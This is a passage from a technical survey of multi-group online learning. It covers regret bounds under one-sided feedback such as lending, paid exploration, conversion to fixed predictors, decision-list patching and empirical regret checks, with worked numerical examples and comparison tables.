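| Smoothed, with a base distribution the program can sample | Any | Pairs, plus two calls for H | √(dT/σ), in expectation | Slightly more than T |
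| From a known list of N profiles | Any | Pairs, plus two calls for H | √T (N ln(\|G\|\|H\|))^(1/4), in expectation; published with √T_g, but with a gap in the proof | About T; about T² in the published version |
| From a known list, one copy of Hedge per profile | Any | None | √(N_g T_g), in expectation | None |
| Independent draws | Independent draws too | Pairs | d^(1/3) T^(2/3), in expectation | Polynomial in T |
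| Independent draws | Any | Pairs | √(dT), for all groups at once with high probability | T + 1 in the theorem; about √T seems to be enough |
| Independent draws, at most k groups per person | Any | H only | √(T_g (d_H + ln k)), in expectation | At most k |

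## When outcomes are seen only for the people who are approved

The methods so far update on every outcome, whatever the program predicted. A lender can't do that, because it learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two more examples. Users rarely check the messages that a filter marks as spam, and a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether they would have reoffended. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long called this one-sided feedback "apple tasting" in 1992, because you can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it.

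### Why wrong rejections persist

Suppose 70% of a group's applicants would repay, and H contains "always approve" and "always reject". The lender approves the group's first five applicants, and there is about a 16% chance that at least three default. If they do, and the lender then rejects everyone else in the group, it sees no more outcomes and its record of the group never changes. Over the next 10,000 applicants it makes about 7,000 mistakes, while "always approve" would make about 3,000. A lender that wrongly approves a whole group soon sees the defaults and can correct itself.

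Helmbold and colleagues quantified this asymmetry in a result that Raman and colleagues restate. If a deterministic learner with full feedback makes at most M₊ wrong approvals and M₋ wrong rejections over T applicants, then some randomized learner with one-sided feedback makes at most M₊ + 2√(T M₋) mistakes on average. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of applicant and only one kind repays. With full feedback, a learner can reject everyone until it sees an applicant who would have repaid, so it makes only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, the bound is 2√T, or 2,000 for a million applicants, and no learner can avoid mistakes of order √T. If instead only one kind defaults, a learner can approve everyone until the first default, so it makes only one mistake even with one-sided feedback.

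### Paying for feedback

Blum and Lykouris use a simpler model, in which the learner decides at the start of each round whether to see the outcome. If it chooses to, it takes a loss of 1 in place of its usual loss for that round. If it doesn't, it learns nothing, even when it approves the person.

A lender can use any method designed for this simpler model. The lender approves everyone whose outcome the method would buy, follows the method's predictions for everyone else, and ignores the outcomes of people approved because of a prediction. Approving a person adds at most 1 to the lender's loss, so the total loss is no higher than in the simpler model, and the method's guarantee still holds.

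Ignoring the outcomes of ordinary approvals wastes free data, but it avoids selection bias. Those outcomes cover only people approved under the current rules, while the bought outcomes can be a random sample. Blum and Lykouris add that paying for feedback is the more realistic model when a program must survey people to learn how a decision turned out.

### Three ways to explore

Blum and Lykouris give three methods for turning an algorithm that needs full feedback into one that buys outcomes. In the two simpler methods, people arrive in phases. The learner buys the outcome of one random person per phase and updates its weights only at the end of the phase. Because the person is chosen at random, the expected regret on that person, multiplied by the length of the phase, equals the regret over the whole phase. Low regret on the bought outcomes therefore implies fairly low regret on everyone.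 All three methods assume that the group sizes are known, but the learner can instead start from a guess and double it when necessary.

**One learner per intersection.** The program runs a separate copy of Hedge in each cell, as before, but divides a cell of n people into n^(2/3) phases of n^(1/3) people each. Hedge's regret on the n^(2/3) bought outcomes is of order n^(1/3)√log N, where N is the number of experts. Multiplying by the phase length gives n^(2/3)√log N, and buying the outcomes costs another n^(2/3). A group can consist of up to 2^|G| cells, and the sum is largest when they are equal in size, so the group's regret is of order

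2^(|G|/3) T_g^(2/3) √log N

**Fixed phases.** To avoid the exponential factor, the program can run one sleeping-experts algorithm for everybody, with T^(2/3) phases of T^(1/3) people. Each person has a chance of T^(−1/3) of being the one whose outcome the program buys, so it buys about T_g/T^(1/3) outcomes from group g. The sleeping regret on those is of order √(T_g log N / T^(1/3)). Multiplying by T^(1/3) gives

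T^(1/6) √(T_g log N)

Approving people in order to see their outcomes adds less regret than this, but the bound depends on the size of the whole population as well as the size of the group.

**Adaptive phases.** To remove that dependence, the program counts each group's arrivals in the current phase and ends the phase when some group g reaches T_g^(1/4). At the start of the phase, it draws a random number between 1 and T_g^(1/4) for each group g and requests the outcome of the group member who arrives in that position. (The published description gives T_g as the upper limit, but the proof needs T_g^(1/4).) If the phase ends before that member arrives, the program records zero loss for all the group's rules.

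At most T_g phases contain a member of g, which gives a regret of order √(T_g log N) on the recorded losses. Multiplying by T_g^(1/4) gives T_g^(3/4)√log N. The program also buys outcomes of g's members on behalf of other groups, and each of these groups adds at most T_g^(3/4) to the cost. The total is of order

|G| T_g^(3/4) √log N

The table compares the bounds for a million people, leaving out constants and √log N.

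| Method | 10 groups, T_g = 10,000 | 10 groups, T_g = 1,000 | 3 groups, T_g = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner per intersection | 4,700 | 1,010 | 200 |
| Fixed phases | 1,000 | 316 | 316 |
| Adaptive phases | 10,000 | 1,780 | 533 |
| For comparison, full feedback (√T_g) | 100 | 32 | 32 |

With ten groups, the bound for adaptive phases is at least the size of the group, so it guarantees nothing. If there are 1,000 experts, √log N is about 2.6, and only fixed phases then give a useful bound for the group of 10,000.

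A smaller group can change the ranking, but only when there are few groups. Learning each intersection separately has a smaller bound than fixed phases if T/T_g exceeds 4^|G|. With ten groups, that threshold is about 1.05 million, which T/T_g cannot reach in a population of a million. With three groups the threshold is 64, and a group of 1,000 in the same population exceeds it with a ratio of 1,000.

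Real families of groups often have fewer cells than the formula assumes. Five yes-or-no attributes define ten groups, but each group splits into only 16 cells. The bound for one learner per intersection then falls from 4,700 to about 1,170 for the group of 10,000, and from 1,010 to about 250 for the group of 1,000.

When there is more than one group, adaptive phases have the best useful bound only with at least 17 groups and about 600 trillion people, ignoring constants. The method is mainly of theoretical interest, because it shows that a bound can depend on T_g without growing exponentially with the number of groups.

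Acharya and colleagues apply the fixed-phase method to rule classes too large to list, using one learner per group. For a class with a separator set of s profiles, the regret with paid feedback is of order

T^(1/6) √T_g (s^(3/4) √log|H| + √log|G|)

This bound is T^(1/6) times their bound for full feedback. In the earlier example of a billion rules based on 30 symptoms, the bound allows about 580,000 extra mistakes on a million people, more than the 500,000 mistakes expected from tossing a coin.

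### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Even with a single group, methods of this kind can't do better than T^(2/3) when they pay for feedback. Suppose the learner buys T^a outcomes. Its regret on them is of order T^(a/2), and scaling up to all T people multiplies this by T^(1−a), which gives T^(1−a/2). The purchases cost another T^a. For a million people:

| Outcomes bought | Cost of buying | Regret from learning |
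|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a = 1/2) | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 10,000 (a = 2/3) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 (a = 5/6) | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The larger of the two exponents, a and 1 − a/2, is smallest when they are equal, which gives a = 2/3. So the best bound to hope for on each group is T_g^(2/3). Blum and Lykouris left open whether any method can achieve it without going through every intersection of groups.

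### Lending is easier than paying for feedback

A lender doesn't have to pay for the outcomes of people it would have approved anyway. Raman and colleagues show that this makes a large difference. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each of N experts and approves an applicant with probability

p = (1 − η) × (the weighted share of experts in favor) + η

After an approval, the algorithm divides each expert's loss by p, the applicant's chance of approval, before updating the experts' weights. After a rejection, it leaves the weights unchanged. An approved applicant who had a 10% chance of approval therefore counts ten times, which makes up for similar rejected applicants whose outcomes the lender never sees. This corrects the selection bias, so the lender can use all the outcomes it observes.

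The expected regret is at most 3√(T ln N). With a million applicants and 1,000 experts, this bound is about 7,900, while a bound of T^(2/3)√ln N would be about 26,300. The best η is about 0.0019, so the extra exploration adds at most about 1,900 approvals. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) uses the same bound in a setting where the learner chooses the order in which it judges people.

Neither paper deals with groups, but a lender can run a separate copy of Raman and colleagues' algorithm in each cell. Their theorem implies that if group g has k cells, the regrets in those cells add up to at most 3√(k T_g ln N).

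Another approach uses sleeping experts. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (Nguyen and Mehta, 2024) studies learners that see only the loss of the option they chose, which is known as bandit feedback. A lender that rejects an applicant doesn't see even that loss, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. But regret depends only on differences between losses, so we can measure every loss relative to rejecting the same applicant. Rejection then always has a loss of 0, which the lender knows without seeing the outcome. If the loss counts mistakes, approval has a relative loss of 1 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan.

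With this change, Nguyen and Mehta's algorithm works for lending. It uses one sleeping expert for each group-rule pair, and with high probability its regret is of order √(T log N) on all groups at once.

The next table uses a million applicants and the ten groups from five attributes. It again leaves out constants and √log N. For the whole population, k is 32.

| Members (T_g) | Separate copies, √(k T_g) | Sleeping experts with bandit feedback, √T | Fixed phases, T^(1/6)√T_g |
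|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5,660 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 1,000 | 316 |

With few attributes, separate copies give the best bounds for small groups. Fixed phases give better bounds once a small group has more than 100 cells.

### How much of the gap remains

For lending, these bounds already reach T_g^(2/3) in two cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. The √T bound is small enough for groups with at least T^(3/4) members, or about 32,000 out of a million. Separate copies are enough for groups with at most T_g^(1/3) cells. It is still an open question whether T_g^(2/3) is possible for smaller groups that split into many cells.

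However, no algorithm can achieve regret of T_g^(2/3) for every number of groups. Nguyen and Mehta prove a similar result for options that are available only in some rounds, and their argument adapts to lending. Suppose a lender guarantees an overall regret below 1,000 on a million applicants from 2,000 separate groups of 500. If everyone would default, each approval adds 1 to the regret against "always reject", so the lender approves fewer than 1,000 people on average. Some group then averages less than half an approval, so the lender probably approves nobody from it.

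Now suppose that everyone in that group would have repaid. The lender behaves exactly as before until it first approves a member, so it probably still rejects all 500. Its expected regret on the group is at least 250. With full feedback, a few outcomes would have revealed the mistake. Testing every group would solve the problem, but the overall regret would then have to grow with the number of groups.

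Recent work has made progress on related problems but hasn't solved this one. Ling and Ziani assume that users arrive at random, and compare their recommender with the best fixed choice of items for each group. When the program recommends one of n items at a time, learning each intersection of groups separately gives a group regret of order √(k n T_g), up to logarithmic factors. Their group-level methods have no such guarantee. Buzaglo and Hazan's *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* gives a T^(2/3) regret bound for bandit feedback with an algorithm that doesn't list the rules, but it doesn't cover groups.

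*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gets closest to the full-feedback rate. Its program chooses which of several AI responses to give each user. In training, each user compares two responses, and that comparison updates all of the user's groups. The average error on a group shrinks like √(log|G|/T_g), which would add up to about √T_g over its members. But the guarantee covers only the final policy and doesn't count poor responses shown during training. A lender could avoid the difficulty the same way if it had a budget for trial loans and didn't count their losses.

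### Who bears the cost of exploration

The methods also differ in whom they use for exploration. With a million people, fixed phases use 1% of every group. One learner per intersection uses 10% of a cell of 1,000 people and 25% of a cell of 64. Adaptive phases use 10% of a group of 10,000 and 20% of a group of 625 to explore for the group itself, and more of its members to explore for overlapping groups. So the last two methods place a heavier burden on small groups, which also have the least data.

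For a lender, exploring means approving people it would otherwise reject. Some repay and benefit, but others default, which costs the lender money and can leave the borrower worse off than a rejection would have. The lender learns from these outcomes and makes better decisions about later applicants from the same group. Group regret is summed over all the group's members, so it can be low even though the earliest members took most of the risk.

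The loss from testing also depends on whom the program tests. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives an example in which some groups lose 1/2 each time they help to test an uncertain option, while others can test it without loss. Lending has a similar pattern. With the earlier losses of 1 for a default and 0.2 for a lost customer, approving someone with an 80% chance of repaying has an expected loss only 0.04 higher than rejecting them. For someone with a 30% chance, the difference is 0.64, 16 times as much.

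Exploring only applicants who just miss approval relies on the program's own estimates, which may be wrong for exactly the groups it rarely approves. If everyone in such a group has a low estimate, the program would never explore any of them. A compromise is to explore people with low estimates less often but never let their chance of approval fall to zero. Dividing the losses by p still corrects for the unequal chances of approval, although the loss estimates become noisier as p gets smaller.

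## Turning the online learner into a fixed predictor

A hospital may prefer to train a rule once on past records, let a regulator examine it, and then use it without collecting more outcomes, rather than use a learner that changes after every outcome. An online learner can produce such a rule if past and future patients are independent draws from one population. All the guarantees below require that assumption, so a lender whose borrowers' repayments depend on the economy is probably better off with a learner that keeps updating.

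### Averaging the predictors from one pass

The standard method is online-to-batch conversion:

1. Put the n past examples in any order and run a sleeping-experts algorithm through them once.
2. Before each example, save the algorithm's current weights. They define a predictor p_t that can make a prediction for anyone.
3. For a new person, pick one of the n saved predictors at random and use it.

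In the small AdaNormalHedge example, the probability of predicting "yes" for someone in both groups was 0.5 before the first person, 0.92 before the second and 0.71 before the third. After a pass through these three people, the averaged predictor predicts "yes" for someone in both groups with probability 0.71, the average of the three. For someone only in B, the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.92 and 0.62, and the average is 0.68.

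To see why averaging works, take a group g and its best rule. Let W_t be the learner's expected loss in round t minus that rule's loss, or zero if the person is outside g. The sum of the W_t is the learner's regret on g against that rule. Since p_t was fixed before person t was drawn, person t is a fair test of it. The expected value of W_t, given the past, is therefore the group's share of the population times the excess error of p_t on g. Let n_g be n times the group's share. Adding up the rounds shows that n_g times the averaged predictor's excess error equals the regret, apart from luck in who happened to arrive. Sun and colleagues bound the luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, on all groups at once,

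excess error on g ≤ Reg(g)/n_g + √(2 ln(|G|/δ)/n_g) + ln(|G|/δ)/n_g

In the earlier case of a thousand groups, a million hypotheses and a group with 10,000 members, the regret bound of 846 contributes 8.5 percentage points. With δ = 5%, the other two terms add about 4.5 points.

A second pass through the same data would invalidate the proof, because the predictors would be tested on people whose data had already been used to train them. Using only the last predictor isn't safe either, because total regret can be low even if the last round is bad.

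Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, adapted this conversion to groups. Their excess error on each group is of order

√(log(|G||H|)/n_g)

A designer who knew in advance which group mattered could fit a rule to that group alone and get √(log|H|/n_g), so covering every group adds only log|G| inside the square root. Tosh and Hsu calculate that Rothblum and Yona's original method needed on the order of 1/ε⁸ examples for an error of ε.

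The theorem's constants are so large that, with a billion pairs and 10,000 group members, the published bound is above 4, although no loss can exceed 1. Tosh and Hsu also use half the data to set learning rates. Sun and colleagues avoid this by using an algorithm that adapts its own rates.

### Patching a predictor group by group

Tosh and Hsu's other algorithm, Prepend, produces a list of rules that is much easier to read. The list starts with the best single rule for everyone. Prepend then repeatedly looks for a group and a rule that beats the current list on that group by more than some tolerance, and puts the pair at the front. It stops when it finds no more such pairs. To predict for a new person, the program goes down the list and uses the first rule whose group contains them.

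In the earlier example with 1,000 people, two patches are enough:

| Current list | Errors on A | Errors on B | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: yes | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| B: no. Everyone else: yes | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| A: yes. Rest of B: no. Everyone else: yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first patch makes the predictions on A worse, and the second fixes them. The list has to develop in stages because group sizes and error rates alone aren't always enough to determine what to predict where groups overlap.

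Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, independently developed essentially the same algorithm, which they called ListUpdate. They intended it for a public contest in which outsiders submit a group that a model serves badly, along with a better rule for that group, and the organizer checks each submission on held-out data. Requiring a better rule screens out groups that are just hard to predict. If the organizer pays in proportion to the group's size times the improvement, the total cost is limited, because every accepted patch lowers the overall error by that amount.

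In the table, the model got worse for A between patches, which shouldn't happen to a model in public use. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore let the list point back to its earlier versions. If a new patch raises the error of a group that an earlier patch helped, the program sends that group's members to the version that had lower error for them.

The drawback of patching is that it needs more data. Let ε be the excess error that the designer accepts on a group, measured as a share of the whole population. Each patch lowers the overall error on the training data by at least ε, so there can be at most 1/ε patches, or 20 if ε is 0.05. With N pairs to choose from, there are about N^(1/ε) possible lists of that length, a number whose logarithm is (ln N)/ε. Choosing among these lists to within an error of ε takes about (ln N)/ε³ examples, compared with (ln N)/ε² for choosing a single pair.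 Using fresh data for every patch would also take about 1/ε³ examples, since each of the 1/ε patches would need 1/ε².

The problem is less serious when there are few groups. A later patch for a group replaces any earlier one for that group, so the list never needs more than |G| patches. Prepend's error is then of order √(|G| log(|G||H|)/n_g).

### Adding noise to the patches

Prepend tests every pair on the same examples, and after enough tests some pair will look good by chance. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) reduces this overfitting with a technique from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect an algorithm's output. The algorithm adds random noise to each comparison and to the tolerance. If no single record has much influence on the list, the list can't fit the sample too closely, so it does about as well on new people. The noise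 required depends on the number of patches, which is small, rather than the number of tests.

This improves the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), so about 1/ε^2.5 examples are enough for error ε. The bound for a group depends on n and the group's size, while Prepend's bound also depends on the size of the smallest group. Mainly large groups benefit. Suppose there are a million examples and the smallest group is 1% of the population. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for a group containing half the population falls from about 5.8 percentage points to 0.8, but the bound for the smallest group rises from 22 to 40.

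Shaky Prepend's bound also contains a factor of ln n, about 14 here, which outweighs the gain even for the large group. So the theorem improves the rate but doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes at this scale. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, with 120 training points and groups of unequal size, a variant that accounts for group size but adds no noise did better than Shaky Prepend. Shaky Prepend also has to list every group and every hypothesis.

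### How much data an oracle needs

Okoroafor combines the averaging method with a pair oracle. The program runs PairVote once through the data and averages the predictors from all the rounds. With high probability, it reaches an error of ε on every group using about

(d_G + d_H)/ε²

examples, up to logarithms. As described earlier, even a learner with unlimited computing time needs this many, so relying on an oracle costs no extra data.

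Multicalibration, by contrast, can require more data when the learner can access the class only through an oracle, as Okoroafor (2026) shows in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*. For a class with a VC dimension of 400 and ε = 0.05, such a learner needs about 3.2 million examples, while one that can list the class needs about 160,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

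The next table compares the methods for achieving low group regret. The actual requirement for each method is its table entry multiplied by the logarithm of the number of pairs or by the VC dimensions.

| Method | Order of examples | At ε = 0.05 | How it finds pairs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged sleeping experts | 1/ε² | 400 | Lists them all | A randomized predictor |
| Averaged PairVote | 1/ε² | 400 | Pair oracle | A randomized predictor |
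| Shaky Prepend | 1/ε^2.5 | 1,800 | Lists them all | A decision list |
| Prepend and ListUpdate | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | Joint search over pairs | A decision list |

For groups based on 20 attributes and 10,000 hypotheses, the earlier limit of 34 on d_G + d_H gives sample sizes of about 13,600 for averaged PairVote and 272,000 for Prepend. But in the version that Okoroafor analyzes, the averaged predictor consists of about 185 million pairs (13,600²), while Prepend's list has at most 20 patches. A hospital with plenty of records might reasonably prefer Prepend because its doctors can read the list.

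### When errors shrink faster

Reaching an error of ε usually takes 1/ε² examples because it is hard to tell a rule that is wrong 45% of the time from one that is wrong 50% of the time. A rule that never makes a mistake on a group is much easier to find, because a single error eliminates a rival. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 examples without an error. About 340 examples are enough to eliminate every such rule from a class of a million, with 95% confidence.

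Group realizability means that every group has a perfect rule in H, though the rule may differ between groups. Tosh and Hsu propose a simple method for this case. For each group, the method picks any rule with no errors on the group's training data. It then predicts for each person by a majority vote among the rules of that person's groups. They state that the error on each group is of order log(|G||H|)/n_g.

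The proof has a mistake, at least in the December 2021 version. It assumes only |G||H| possible votes, but each group can be assigned any of the |H| rules, so there can be as many as |H|^|G|. The theorem also fails. Suppose a hospital system has 100,000 wards with about 10 training patients each, 20 equally common kinds of patient in every ward, and an outcome that is always yes. H contains "always yes" and, for each kind of patient in each ward, a rule that predicts no only for those patients. Nearly every ward has a kind of patient missing from its data, so the rule chosen for the ward may be wrong about that kind. If every ward appears in G twice, under slightly different definitions, the ward's two wrong votes can outvote the correct rule for the whole population. One patient in 20 then gets a wrong prediction, while the theorem allows about one in 750.

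Other methods achieve the rate. In *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) look for a single function that fits all the training data and, on every group, matches some rule in H. The rules for overlapping groups must therefore agree on shared members. Any such function has an error of order (d_G + d_H)/n_g, up to logarithmic factors, even if there are infinitely many groups.

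This is surprising because the set of functions being searched can have infinite VC dimension. If every person is a separate group and H contains "always yes" and "always no", the set includes every possible function. The method still works because the guarantee concerns one group at a time, and within a group each of these functions behaves like a single member of H.

Finding the function is NP-hard, even when the groups are few enough to list and fitting a rule to any one group is easy. Ardeshir and colleagues suggest letting the groups' rules disagree and combining them with a sleeping-experts algorithm.

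Few real groups have perfect rules, but Sun and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. Fix any weights on the group-rule pairs and predict by the usual vote. For a random person, let W be the vote's expected loss minus the loss of g's best rule, or zero if the person is outside g. The group-wise Bernstein condition requires some constant κ such that, for every choice of weights,

E[W²] ≤ κ E[W]

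So a vote that often differs from the group's best rule must be clearly worse than that rule. The condition holds with κ = 1 if the group's best rule makes no errors. For yes-or-no outcomes, it also holds with κ = 5 if H contains the best possible classifier for the group and every member's chance of a yes is at most 40% or at least 60%.

The fast rate also needs a sleeping-experts algorithm whose regret is of order √(V log N) + log N, where V is the sum of the squared differences W_t² instead of the number of members. Let S be n_g times the excess error. The condition keeps V to about κS, so S is at most of order √(κS log N) + log N. Solving for S gives order (κ + 1) log N, so the excess error, S/n_g, shrinks like 1/n_g. Noise matters less as the learner improves, because the learner differs from the best rule less often. The learner doesn't need a list of the groups that satisfy the condition,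 and the other groups keep the usual square-root rate. But the constants are large, so with a billion pairs and κ = 5, the faster bound is tighter than the ordinary one only for groups with more than about 30,000 members.

It may seem enough for each group's best rule to beat its rivals by a wide margin on the group as a whole. Sun and colleagues disprove this with three kinds of people:

| Kind | Share of the population | Chance of a yes | Groups |
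|---|---|---|---|
| a | 25% | 0 | First |
| b | 25% | 1 | Second |
| c | 50% | 1/2 + s, where s is small | Both |

The only rules are "always no", which is clearly best for the first group, and "always yes", which is clearly best for the second. Both lead clearly because of a and b, where the right prediction is obvious. The learner still has to decide about c, and the right choice depends on whether s is positive or negative. If s is 0.01 and there are 1,000 examples, c has about 500 people and about 255 yes outcomes, give or take 11, so the no outcomes will often outnumber the yes outcomes even though yes is more likely. A wrong choice gives one of the groups an excess error of 4s/3, or 1.3 points. With n examples, no learner can reliably detect the sign of s when its size is much smaller than 1/√n, so excess errors of that order are unavoidable.

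A margin within every set of people who belong to exactly the same groups would be enough. In this example, that would mean a clear margin among the people of kind c.

### Giving identical people the same prediction

An averaged predictor picks a saved round at random and then often picks a random pair. If it approves a given type of applicant with probability 0.7, two identical applicants get different answers 42% of the time. The rejected applicant could reasonably complain, or apply again to get another random draw.

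With a convex loss such as squared error, the program can report the average prediction, as before. For yes-or-no decisions, always choosing the likelier answer can increase the error rate. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of people, every outcome is yes, and each of three rules predicts yes for a different kind and no for the other two. Picking a rule at random is wrong two thirds of the time, the same as each rule alone. But each person has a one-third chance of getting a yes, so always choosing the likelier answer gives everyone a no, which is wrong every time.

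Okoroafor instead makes the random choices once, before anyone applies, using a method that Noarov and Roth developed for multicalibration:

1. Put all possible records in a fixed order, such as by income, then age, and so on.
2. Take a fresh sample of people and cut the order at their records, which divides the possible records into many small cells. (These are different from the earlier cells of people with identical memberships.)
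3. Draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each cell and keep it permanently.
4. Say yes to a person if their cell's number is no greater than the averaged predictor's probability of a yes.

Identical people now always get the same prediction. The group guarantees still hold because the random rounding errors average out across many separate cells. With 10,000 equally likely cells, for example, rounding typically changes a group's error by at most half a percentage point, measured as a share of the whole population.

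This averaging fails if one exact record is very common, because a single random number would then determine the answer for everyone with that record. The program therefore uses a second fresh sample that includes outcomes to find which answer is better for each record in it. If 10% of applicants have the same record and 70% of them repay, a sample of 10,000 shows clearly that the program should approve them all. If the sample doesn't show which answer is better, the two have similar losses, so using the random number does little harm.

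Each of the two extra samples needs about d_G/ε² people, up to logarithmic factors, and no additional oracle calls. But the fixed version is slower at making predictions. In the 20-attribute example, a random draw from the averaged predictor looks up 13,600 pairs, while the fixed version has to look up all 185 million to compute the exact probability of a yes.

Rounding also leaves some of the unfairness in place. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar can fall into different cells and get opposite answers only because of the random numbers drawn for those cells. An applicant whose cell drew an unfavorable number will get the same answer every time they apply.

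## Checking a learner's regret on each group with data

Regret bounds describe the worst case, and for small groups they often allow more loss than a coin toss. Anyone with a complete log of a running learner can compute its actual regret instead:

1. In every round, log the person's groups, the prediction, the outcome and the loss. If the learner randomizes, log its probabilities and use the expected loss, which removes the luck of the draw.
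2. For each group, fit the best hypothesis in hindsight to the group's members. For linear models, this takes one least-squares regression per group.
3. Subtract that hypothesis's running loss from the learner's, and plot the difference against the share of the group seen so far. Acharya and colleagues use this horizontal axis so that large and small groups fit on one plot.
4. Draw the same curve for the whole population, and repeat everything for a simple baseline, such as one learner that handles everybody.
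5. Compare the final regret with the bound.
6. Rerun the learner on the same people in a different order, using several random shuffles and at least one sorted order.

A lender sees outcomes only for the people it approved. It can still estimate the losses in steps 2 and 3 by dividing each observed loss by the person's chance of approval, as before. But a rerun in step 6 might approve people the lender rejected, whose outcomes it never saw.

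The shape of a curve usually reveals more than its last point.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A group's regret rises in a straight line while the overall curve stays flat | The learner uses one rule for everybody, and this group needs a different one |
| Regret rises quickly and then levels off | The normal cost of learning |
| Regret is flat until a new kind of person starts arriving, and then climbs | The learner has fitted the earlier arrivals and adapts slowly |
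| Regret falls below zero | The learner combines rules and beats every single one |
| Regret is low but the loss is high | The rules or the features are inadequate |

One can tell a straight line from a curve that is levelling off by comparing the regret at the halfway point with the final regret. If a group grows from 25,000 to 50,000 members, linear regret doubles, regret of order √T_g grows by 41%, and logarithmic regret grows by only 7%.

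Comparing the final regret with the bound is a much weaker test, as the first experiment below shows.

### Five groups of shapes and colours

Acharya and colleagues tested their method, which gives each group its own regression and uses AdaNormalHedge to choose among them. Their synthetic data contain 100,000 people with 20 random features. Each person has one of three shapes and one of two colours, which makes five groups. Each group has its own random linear rule, so each person gets two candidate outcomes, one from their shape and one from their colour. The researchers combine the two in four ways: the mean, the smaller, the larger, or the outcome from whichever group comes first in a fixed order (green, square, red, triangle, circle).

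The baseline is a single online ridge regression trained on everyone. Its features include group membership, so it can raise or lower its predictions for a whole group, but it can't give a feature more weight in one group than in another.

Each cell of the table gives the baseline's regret, the algorithm's regret and the total loss of the group's best linear model, averaged over ten random shuffles.

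| Group | Members | Mean | Smaller | Larger | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 49,857 | 15.3 / 0.7 / 23.6 | 21.6 / 0.8 / 63.5 | 22.8 / 0.9 / 32.5 | 28.8 / −38.6 / 77.1 |
| Square | 30,044 | 15.4 / 0.6 / 14.1 | 64.2 / 0.9 / 15.2 | 17.9 / 0.5 / 36.9 | 92.1 / −0.3 / 54.9 |
| Triangle | 20,099 | 12.1 / 0.8 / 9.4 | 12.5 / 0.6 / 26.4 | 29.5 / 0.9 / 9.4 | 12.0 / −15.2 / 30.7 |
| Green | 59,985 | 10.0 / −14.1 / 38.8 | 14.6 / −43.1 / 97.4 | 8.7 / −23.3 / 65.4 | 75.9 / 1.3 / 29.0 |
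| Red | 40,015 | 14.8 / −1.8 / 26.4 | 21.6 / −16.7 / 69.7 | 12.5 / −23.5 / 62.4 | 112.5 / 0.0 / 78.3 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 0.8 / −39.9 / 89.2 | 1.0 / −94.9 / 202.3 | 0.9 / −67.0 / 148.1 | 1.3 / −185.8 / 294.4 |

The baseline shows the first pattern in the list. Its regret on the whole population is about 1, which is nearly perfect by the ordinary standard, but its regret on every group grows linearly. When the outcome is the mean, the best linear model's loss averages about 33 over the six rows, and the algorithm's loss is about 20 lower than the baseline's. For the other three rules, the best linear model's loss averages about 79, 59 and 94, and the algorithm's loss is lower than the baseline's by about 48, 34 and 93, respectively.

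Checking regret against the bound would not have revealed the baseline's poor performance on circles. With 25 features, including the group indicators, d ln(1 + T_g) + √(T_g ln|G|) is about 570 for circles, ignoring constants. The algorithm's regret of 0.7 is far below that, but so is the baseline's 15.3. The bound grows with the number of circles, and at its current rate the baseline's regret would exceed it only after about 22 million circles. A regret above the bound would point to a bug or a broken assumption, but a regret below it is weak evidence that the learner is good.

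The experiment omits an obvious baseline, a separate regression for each of the six combinations of shape and colour. The smallest combination has about 8,000 people, which is plenty to fit a regression on 20 features. Under the mean and the fixed order, each combination follows a single linear rule, so six separate regressions would probably have beaten the algorithm. The synthetic results therefore show a large gain over one shared model, but not over every simple alternative.

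### How regret can be negative

Many of the algorithm's regrets in the table are below zero, although each of its learners fits only linear models. This happens because people belong to several groups and the algorithm can follow different learners for different members of the same group.

Suppose there are 1,000 circles, half of them green and half red, with one feature x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is x for every green circle and 1 − x for every red circle. The best linear model for circles predicts 0.5 for all of them. Adding colour as an input doesn't help, because it only lets the model shift all its predictions for one colour by the same amount. The model's squared error averages 1/12 per circle, or about 83 in total. A program that follows the green learner for green circles and the red learner for red ones soon makes almost no errors, so its regret on circles is about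 −83.

The algorithm's regret on green people can't be negative in this example, because a single linear model is perfect for them. The fixed-order results show the same contrast. Green people all follow the same rule, and the algorithm's regret on them is 1.3. Circles follow two different rules depending on their colour, and the algorithm's loss on them is half that of the best linear model.

Negative regret on a group can also hide high regret on part of it. Ling and Ziani prove that, for their recommender, a group's regret exactly equals the sum of the regrets on its intersections with other groups, minus the advantage of choosing the best option for each intersection separately. The same calculation works for prediction. If the program predicts 0.5 for all red circles and is perfect on green ones, its regret on red circles is about 42, but its regret on all circles is 42 − 83 = −41, where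 83 is the advantage of choosing the best prediction for each color separately.

Their simulation with board-game ratings is an example. It has nine overlapping groups of users, defined by the themes they like, and runs for ten million rounds. When the program recommended five games at a time from a list of 15, the methods that pool data by group had an average group regret of about −82,000, but their average regret on the intersections was between 74,000 and 80,000. A method that learned each intersection separately had an average regret of about 34,000 on them. Computing regret on the larger intersections is therefore worthwhile, even if the guarantee doesn't cover them.

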